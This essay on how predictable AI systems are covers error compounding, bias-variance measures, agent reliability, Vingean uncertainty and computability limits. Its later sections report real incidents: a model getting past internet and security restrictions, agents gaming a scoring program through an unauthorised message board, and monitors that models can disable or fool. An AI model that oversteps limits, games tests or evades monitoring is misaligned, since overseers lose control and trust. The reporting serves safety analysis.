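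Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can be hard to predict. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer was deterministic, yet he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. A user sending a prompt for the first time is in a similar position.

### How small errors add up

Small chances of error matter much more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of having made no errors drops below one half at the 69th step. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 100 steps right, the agent would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable at each step.

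This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the errors. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error, and its chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. A proof assistant catches every invalid step, so a model with a fairly high error rate can still produce a flawless proof of many thousands of steps. An agent can't always recover in this way, because some actions, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone.

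The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and then gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99 runs. Each step is right 99 per cent of the time, yet the agent completes all 100 steps in 99 per cent of runs. To predict success on a long task from success on single steps, an observer therefore has to know whether errors tend to occur in the same runs and how many the agent repairs.

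### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that makes the same mistake every time is wrong but easy to predict. Statisticians separate this kind of error from the kind that changes between runs. Let t be the right answer, y the model's answer in one run and m its average answer over all runs. The error in one run is

y − t = (y − m) + (m − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(y − t)² = (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

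Now take the average over all runs. The middle term disappears, because m − t is the same in every run and y − m averages to zero. This leaves

average squared error = variance + bias²,

where the variance is the average of (y − m)² and the bias is m − t.

Suppose the right answer is 42, and a model answers 40 in half of its runs and 46 in the other half. Its average answer is 43, so its squared bias is 1. Both answers are 3 away from the average, so the variance is 9. These add up to 10, which equals the average squared error, (4 + 16)/2.

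Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, here 9/10, or 0.9. For a set of questions, researchers divide the summed variance by the summed total error. The result ranges from 0, if every error is the same in every run, to 1, if the errors cancel out on average. It describes errors in answers, not preference coherence.

### Three models and ten questions

On yes-or-no questions, we can score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the target is always 1. If a model is right in a fraction p of its runs, its average score is p. Its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p.

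The table compares three hypothetical models that answer the same ten questions many times. Model A is always right on seven questions and always wrong on the other three. Model B is right in 70 per cent of runs on every question, and Model C is right in 99 per cent. The last column shows how often an observer who knows these success rates can correctly predict whether an answer will be right.

| Model | Total variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Correct predictions |
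|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 2.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 70% |
| C | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 99% |

Model C scores as the most incoherent of the three, even though it is right 99% of the time and so is easy to predict. Its score is high because it makes very few errors and none of them is systematic. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would be as unpredictable as possible on yes-or-no questions, but would score only 0.5, less than B. If a model has the same chance p of being right on every such question, its error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, which is its accuracy.

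So error-incoherence does not measure how unpredictable a system is, but it is useful for deciding what to do about mistakes. Taking the majority of several answers would remove nearly all of C's errors but none of A's. Potash's comparison of GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same contrast in probability judgments.

### The hot mess theory and its test

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed what he called the *hot mess theory*, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The study recorded people's opinions and did not measure how the entities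 behave.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, turned the idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They asked whether AI systems will tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by acting erratically, which would show up as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all available by mid-2025.

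The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to the prospect of being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works with probabilities, and checked that other versions gave similar results.

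The clearest finding is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer or took more actions on. In the Qwen3 family, this relationship was nearly the same for small and large models on science questions, even though the large ones were more accurate.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The same happened with software repairs when they split the runs by number of actions. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot produce this result.

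The effect of model size was less uniform. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long Qwen3-32B, the largest model of that family in the study, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, variance also became a smaller share of the error as the models grew. On the hardest ones, its share stayed the same or increased, though this trend was noisy.

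In a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Given a position written as digits, a model predicted the program's next step. The researchers then let each model follow its own predictions, so an early error affected every later position. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests they learned where the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

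Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as expected from theory. If each answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four but leaves the bias unchanged, which lowers error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging sixteen lowers it to 0.2. In a test with o4-mini that averaged up to 32 answers, the variance fell at about the expected rate. Averaging suits questions better than actions, because an agent usually can't repeat an action such as a bank transfer and average the results.

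Larger *reasoning budgets*, which allow a model to think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about length, because the two measure different things. A model that thinks unusually long without being told to may be doing so because it is stuck, in which case the length didn't cause the trouble. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, so this is only one possible explanation.

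### What the critics said

The paper drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong, partly for its wording. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense but relies on the everyday meaning to make its conclusions sound important. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally "incoherent" although it would hardly ever do anything wrong, while a broken program that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly "coherent". Models C and A above illustrate the same problem.

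This criticism is right, and the researchers largely accepted it. One of them replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in much of the paper and clarified in the blog post that they meant the make-up of the errors, not their number.

Another criticism is that the paper emphasised model size selectively. According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The researchers answered that two of their three main comparisons clearly showed more error-incoherence with greater intelligence. But these were the opinion survey and the bowl-shaped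 surface, neither of which measured a language model doing ordinary work. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

Readers also suggested that longer runs might give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model is answering. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one could support any of them. The experiments do not rule this out. If this explanation is right, an observer could still take an unusually long chain of thought as a sign that another run might end differently, but the correlation would be weaker evidence of how intelligence affects a system.

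The largest disagreement is over what these findings mean for much more powerful AI. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their general reason is that systems that reliably optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which developers have built anyway by training for it. It also points out that the small models on the bowl-shaped surface fell short because they lacked skill, so their errors are weak evidence about a skilled system with the wrong goal.

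Another worry is a system that behaves well during testing while planning to do something else later. The researchers replied that such a system would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the tests include the situation in which the system acts on its plan. The researchers also defended extrapolation in general, arguing that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones. This is true of overall error, but their own results on size are inconsistent, so there is no clear trend to extend.

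Hägele and colleagues conceded that they had overstated some of the implications. In the revised post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and name the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding. That finding seems solid for 2025 models, at least as a correlation.

However, this measure covers only part of what an observer would like to predict. It treats two runs as identical if they pass the same tests, even if they repair the program in completely different ways and someone reviewing the changes would consider them different.

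### Succeeding every time

Companies that use AI agents care whether an agent will do a job properly every time. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 in each of eight independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds in all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts *pass^k*, and the chance of succeeding in at least one of them *pass@k*. For the same agent, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999 per cent.

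The difference between pass@k and pass^k helps explain how a system can be superb at mathematics and still unreliable at office work. If a model attempts a proof eight times and Lean accepts one attempt, the seven failures have wasted only time and money, so pass@k is the relevant figure for a mathematician with a proof assistant. A customer who receives the wrong refund is not helped by seven others receiving the right one, so a company that uses a model to issue refunds needs a high pass^k.

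The average success rate is not enough to calculate either figure. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task. A second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Their averages are the same, but the first has a pass^8 of 43 per cent and the second has one of 90 per cent. The second agent is also easier to work with, because a company that knows which tasks the agent fails can give them to somebody else.

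### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

Rabanser and colleagues measured such differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks, GAIA, had 165 research questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other, from a test called τ-bench, simulated airline customer service. Almost half of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the researchers used only the 26 that others had verified. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

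Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The preprint's earlier formula contained a statistical mistake that gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. Four readers noticed it independently, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its results.

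By this measure, agents that can do a task often succeed on only some runs. Across runs, they tend to choose similar kinds of action, such as searching or opening a file, but in a different order. The amount of computation they use also varies, especially on the research questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their gain in reliability was smaller than their gain in accuracy.

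The researchers also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models are better *calibrated*, which means that their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help separate its successes from its failures. Newer models have generally become better at distinguishing the two on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models have become worse.

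Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changes in wording and conditions, and the accuracy of the agents' confidence into an overall reliability score. They concluded that two years of rapid progress in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the research questions, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

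How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, the weakest agent has an accuracy of 16.7 per cent and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable one has an accuracy of 74.6 per cent and a reliability of 0.87. The rise in accuracy is much larger in absolute terms, but the two rises are similar when measured by how much they close the gap to a perfect score. The gap in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58 per cent, and the share of failed tasks falls by 70 per cent. Reliability had less room to rise because several parts of its score, such as coping with broken tools, were already close to their maximum.

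Outcome consistency is also hard to separate from ability. The weakest agent in the table scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly. An agent with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent scores only 0.55, and the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87. Some of this follows from the formula. An agent with an average success rate of 95 per cent cannot score below (1.9 − 1)², or 0.81, however its failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would automatically be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ a lot in how regularly they fail.

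The study also covers only two kinds of task, with one set of supporting software for each. Five runs are too few to measure rare failures, and they make an erratic agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because its share of successes in so few runs differs from one half by chance.

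Some variation is also desirable. People who ask for ideas want different ones each time, and choosing unpredictably is good play in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

The same model can score quite differently on the two tests. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8 per cent and an overall consistency of 0.61 on one test, and 79.5 per cent and 0.84 on the other. In late November 2026, GPT-5.5 was still among the newest models on Princeton's tracker, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The models behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026 may be much steadier in everyday work than their predecessors, but we can't tell from these measurements.

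A company can test a newer model on its own tasks, but it needs many runs to rule out rare failures. An agent that fails one time in ten still has a 43 per cent chance of passing eight runs in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails in less than 1 per cent of runs, the company would need 299 successes in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The result would still apply only to that version of the model and to requests like the ones in the test.

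## What an observer can predict about a strong reasoner

Repeated testing shows how often an agent succeeds at tasks like those in the test. But people mostly want strong reasoners for tasks that nobody has tried yet, so an observer has to forecast from something else, such as the system's goals and how good it is at achieving goals. These forecasts can predict the outcome very reliably but be nearly useless for predicting the steps the system will take to reach it.

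### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and all the turns were different.

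The passenger can predict the end of the drive but nothing in the middle, and most forecasts don't work like this. An astronomer who wants to know where a planet will be next year calculates its path step by step. Some processes allow a shortcut. For example, a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is an even number. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for any minute along the way, such as minute 37.

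Yudkowsky writes that he is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of the outcome, which is that Kasparov will win.

The Elo rating system used in chess quantifies such forecasts. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula does not predict which moves the player will make. Suppose the stronger player has three equally good moves on each of 40 turns and picks among them at random. An observer who knew all three candidates every time would still guess the whole sequence correctly only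 about once in 12 billion billion games (3^40).

### Deep Blue and its random double

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains why an observer can't predict the exact moves of a more skilled player. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a machine that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win.

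The entry separates the two kinds of knowledge with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. These probabilities can be well calibrated without being informative, for example if the opponent gives each of 20 legal moves 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. The opponent assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but has a much better chance of beating RandomBlue.

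If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, it has probably found an advantage the opponent missed, and the opponent should expect to do worse than before. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The opponent's forecasts of single moves therefore leave out the knowledge that Deep Blue is trying to win. They do so only because real observers have limited computing power, since a reasoner without that limit could work out from the moves how the game would end.

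*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof of the same idea. It defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict what such a system will do, even if they know its final goals.

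This proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out predicting every decision, but a weak player can still predict that a grandmaster will take a queen left undefended. It also assumes that the person predicts unaided. An engineer need not be clever to predict what a program will do if they can run a second copy on the same inputs, with every source of chance removed. In a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them with a better one. Arbital allows for this exception, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

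Yampolskiy also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since its moves are exactly as hard to predict as Deep Blue's. A system can be hard to predict because it is brilliant or because it is erratic, but the outcome becomes more certain only when the system is brilliant.

### What the passenger has to know

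The passenger can make the forecast about the airport without knowing any details about the city, but it holds only if the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

For AI systems, the goal is the hardest thing to establish. A chess program's goal is to win, because its programmers wrote that into it. A language model's goal comes from a prompt and from training, and the two may conflict. Knowing the model's ability is not enough either, because the model may not use it. Everitt and colleagues found models that could have built taller towers than they did, and the model that Arghal and colleagues tested took a detour to pick up a useless key.

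Even a correct forecast covers only what the goal specifies. The passenger can predict the arrival but not whether the friend will speed or drive through a red light. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe or have unwanted side effects. An observer who cares about the path has to predict it separately, which is harder when the system is more skilful because it has more paths to choose from.

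Arbital suggests that if a system's past actions have all led to the same kind of result, that result may be its goal, and an observer can expect its future actions to lead to it too. An observer can also recognise an effective method without knowing the goal it serves. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for.

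Predicting a system's behaviour depends as much on knowing where it can act as on knowing its goals. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice is confident of this because they know what the program is connected to. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a networked computer can act in far more ways, and its operators may not know the limits of what it can reach.

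### Questions that no general method can settle

Prediction also has mathematical limits. Yampolskiy cites the best known of them, *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what a program does, such as eventually printing the word "yes", and not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

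The reason is that such a method could also decide whether any given program ever stops. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program prints "yes". For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P, discards its output and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P stops, so running the checker on it also determines whether P stops.

Turing showed in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. In a common modern version of the argument, someone claims to have such a method, a checker called H. A critic then writes a program D that contains a description of its own code and runs H on it. If H predicts that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so no such checker exists.

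Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. A one-line program that prints "yes" is easy to predict, and a method that may answer "don't know" can be right about many harder programs. The theorem also relies on programs that may run for ever. If a program always stops within a million steps, an observer can find out what it does by running it. Limiting the length of a language model's answers also limits the number of steps it runs, so an observer can in principle predict its reply to one prompt if they can reproduce its random choices and the server's rounding. In practice, nobody can try every prompt, and an agent's later prompts include responses from the outside world.

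Yampolskiy mentions Stephen Wolfram's related claim that an observer can learn what some programs do only by running them. But he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes of this kind are predictable when described without the small details. The passenger's forecast also leaves out the small details.

### The agent that does the opposite

The program D defeats the checker by consulting a forecast about itself. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), makes a similar argument about people. It was already well known that announcing a forecast can make it false. If an insurer refuses to cover a driver because it expects him to have another accident, he may start driving carefully and prove the insurer wrong. Psychologists could avoid this problem by keeping their forecasts secret, but Scriven described a case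 in which he thought secrecy would not help.

An agent may want above all to prove a forecaster wrong. Scriven defines such an agent as one that values surprising the forecaster more than the difference between its best and worst options. If the best option is worth 5, the worst 3 and a surprise 4, the agent will take even the worst option to cause a surprise.

Such an agent could choose at random among n options, and the forecaster would then be right only one time in n. If the agent knows everything the forecaster knows about it and has time to do the same calculation, it can do better by working out the forecast and choosing something else. The forecast is then always wrong, whereas a random choice between two options would make it wrong only half the time.

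Suppose the forecaster's information implied a correct forecast, for instance that the agent will choose tea. The agent has the same information, so it would know the forecast and choose coffee instead. The forecast would then be false, which contradicts the assumption. So the information implies either a false forecast or none.

Scriven argues that forecasting the opposite of what was first predicted is not very informative when the agent has many options, because it excludes only one of them. Reversing the forecast before settling on it doesn't help either, since the agent will work out whichever forecast comes last. He accepts some limits. An outsider may predict the agent correctly if the agent lacks the outsider's information or doesn't care about the forecast. An agent with two options also can't prove both forecasters wrong if one predicts tea and the other predicts coffee.

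In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a reply submitted later in 1965, Lewis and Richardson found that this argument has a hidden premise, which is that the forecaster and the agent can both finish their calculations. If the forecaster can't finish, that shows only that this forecaster was too slow, and if the agent can't, it never learns what to avoid. But each has to work out what the other will do, so the amount of calculation each one needs depends on how much the other does.

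Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each needs at least one more unit of computing than the other has. Against an agent with 10 units, a forecaster with 11 finishes and predicts correctly. An agent with 12 units beats that forecaster, and a forecaster with 13 predicts that agent. There is no pair of numbers for which both finish. So for every agent there may be a forecaster who can predict it, and for every forecaster an agent who can escape, without there being any agent that nobody can predict. (Similarly, everyone has a mother, but nobody is everyone's mother.)

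Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe that the forecaster and the agent can both finish their calculations, and they took Scriven's strange conclusion as evidence that the two can't. They also considered an agent with no limit on its calculations. If the forecaster has no limit either, and the two can't both finish, then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

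Forecasters usually have the advantage over current AI systems. A company can copy its model, put the copy in a similar situation and watch what it does, without telling the model the result. To make the forecast fail, the model would need the company's data, enough time to repeat the analysis and a strong tendency to act against predictions. A forecast that the model can't work out may well be correct.

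### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour by treating it as if it held a belief with a certain strength. A doctor who thinks that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease should give consistent answers to "How likely is it?", "Would you order a test?" and "Would you take this bet on it?" If a model's answers fit together in this way, an observer who has heard some of them can predict the others.

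Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case, with 500 of each, and asked every model 16 questions about each case. In the first kind, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

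Three of the 16 questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. In one set, the first question required a yes if the probability was above 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that won 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. With a probability of p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 20 per cent. In the third, missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, which leads to the same threshold. A model that maximised its average result would answer all three alike.

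The researchers described each case by a single number z between 0 and 1, the strength of the supposed belief. For a yes-or-no question j, their formula was

log-odds of answering yes = aⱼ + bⱼ × (log-odds of z),

where aⱼ and bⱼ are fixed for each question and bⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. For a threshold of 20 per cent, b could be 3 and a 4.16. A model with a belief of 0.3 would then say yes about 83 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 0.1 about 8 per cent. The larger b is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes at the threshold.

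The researchers set the numbers for each question using some of the cases and made forecasts for others. In one test, they estimated z from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. In another, they did the reverse. Their main measure, *concordance*, is the share of pairs of answers that the forecasts put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the forecasts accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

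When the researchers fitted the formula without any bets, or without one of the three subjects, it still accurately predicted the best models' answers about the part left out, but its accuracy fell significantly for weaker models. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts. An observer often needed only one answer. For the best models, the reply to a plain request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers together.

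Smolin and Wilder examined the thresholds of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched from no to yes near the threshold that its instructions implied, however the question was worded. The two weaker models switched at different points for different wordings, and models often said yes to a bet only at a higher probability. An observer could still predict some of the weaker models' behaviour, but only after learning how each wording shifted it.

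This is good evidence that capability can make a model easier to predict, and it supports the sound part of the old expectation. Once a model's belief and the threshold are known, only one answer is right, and more capable models give it more often. The study doesn't show that mathematical ability is the cause, because it ranked nine models by a general index of ability, and models that score well on that index differ from weaker ones in many other ways.

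The tasks were also narrow. Each case required a single true-or-false decision, whereas an agent repairing software makes hundreds of choices, few of them between yes and no. The observer needed the model's answers to other questions about the same case. A high concordance means only that the observer ranked the cases in the right order. A pair with one obviously ill patient and one obviously healthy patient counts as much as a pair of borderline patients, so the score may be higher than an observer would achieve on borderline cases alone.

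The researchers kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were readable. This removed hardly any cases for the strongest models but 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If unreadable answers tend to come from confusing cases, the weaker models were even less predictable than their scores suggest.

### Reading the chain of thought

Unlike chess machines, reasoning models give an observer a written record of the steps before the answer. The record's usefulness depends partly on whether it influences the answer.

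Smolin and Wilder tested this with two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and one of Google's small Gemma models. For each of 30 cases per subject, they had a model reason about the case five times without asking it to settle on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that shared reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

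A model's answers to a given case were much more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. In a simplified example, a model answers 0.3 and 0.5 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.5 and 0.7 after another. The averages are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance between these averages is 0.01, and the variance around each of them is also 0.01, so the reasoning accounts for half of the total.

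Reading the reasoning in a run should therefore help an observer forecast the model's next answer in that run. In the same study, answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted a model's other answers better than answers from a different run, sometimes by a lot. But answers from a different run still helped, so the runs had a good deal in common.

This result shows that the words affect the answer, but not that they do so for the reasons stated in the text. An observer who takes the text at face value may therefore wrongly predict what the model will do. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure its blocks again and then didn't. Some of the models that Ren and colleagues trained began with a warning about a harmful request and then fulfilled it.

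A stricter test is whether the reasoning helps an observer predict answers to altered questions. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too low. An observer who believes this will predict that the model would recommend approving the same applicant with twice the income. If the bank doubles the figure and the model still advises refusal, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

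Such a test needs a comparison with observers who haven't read the reasoning, because many answers are easy to guess without it. If observers correctly predict 80 per cent of the model's answers to the altered cases without the reasoning and 81 per cent with it, reading it has barely helped them. The alterations should include details that the model never mentioned, such as the applicant's name, because a chain of thought can give true reasons and leave out the one that mattered most.

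A written plan can be useful even if it misstates the model's reasons, because a model that has to write out its work to complete a long task will probably reveal what it is working on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded in June that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning would probably work. It found that monitoring systems already in use had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and a model could disable or fool them.

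### What people foresaw in 2026

METR also found in its assessment that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. So before July, observers had reason to expect that agents would sometimes break rules to get a result.

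OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case involving the model that had disproved the Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. In one test, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report the result only in an internal chat channel. But the task came from a public contest whose rules required entrants to submit their results on a public website. The model followed those rules and got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet.

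An observer who knew the goal and the model's skill could have predicted that it would improve on the existing method. As with the company's rule about deleting records, logic did not determine which of the two conflicting instructions the model would follow. The model's persistence made the difference, since earlier models had given up on the public submission and this one spent an hour looking for a way to make it.

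In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. It openly described the workaround in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Anyone reading these would have had a warning, which supports METR's view of monitoring. But this one case doesn't show that other models will be as open, or that this model always is.

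OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can interrupt it. The monitor only has to detect where a series of steps is heading, not predict days of work in advance. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, and that training this model to retain them helped it follow them, so some of the overreach may have come from forgotten instructions.

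To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Even these replays didn't perfectly predict the model's behaviour, because chance and small differences in the reconstructed situations sometimes led it to act differently.

Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, then spent days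 trying to make the scoring program accept it.

The agents were supposed to be working separately, so the people who set up the test almost certainly didn't expect them to cooperate. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, so knowing what most of them did would not have been enough to predict what a particular one would do.

Observers were at first mistaken even about the agents' goal. The Decoder initially reported that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents had focused on the scoring program. Both accounts fit a desire for a high score. An observer might have predicted that desire from how developers train agents, but anyone who assumed that the agents wanted to solve the tasks as intended would have predicted wrongly.

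The findings come from a brief investigation in which three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the report. Before the findings appeared, The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to find the agents' "motives" and how training and working conditions had produced them. Knowing this would help observers forecast outcomes, because those forecasts fail when the observer has the goal wrong.

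## What a proof about a system guarantees

An observer may be able to prove limits on a system's behaviour without knowing its goals. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, and engineers already use it for some aircraft and spacecraft software. Some researchers want to use it to control powerful AI systems, and AI systems that are strong at formal reasoning could help them find the proofs.

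### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
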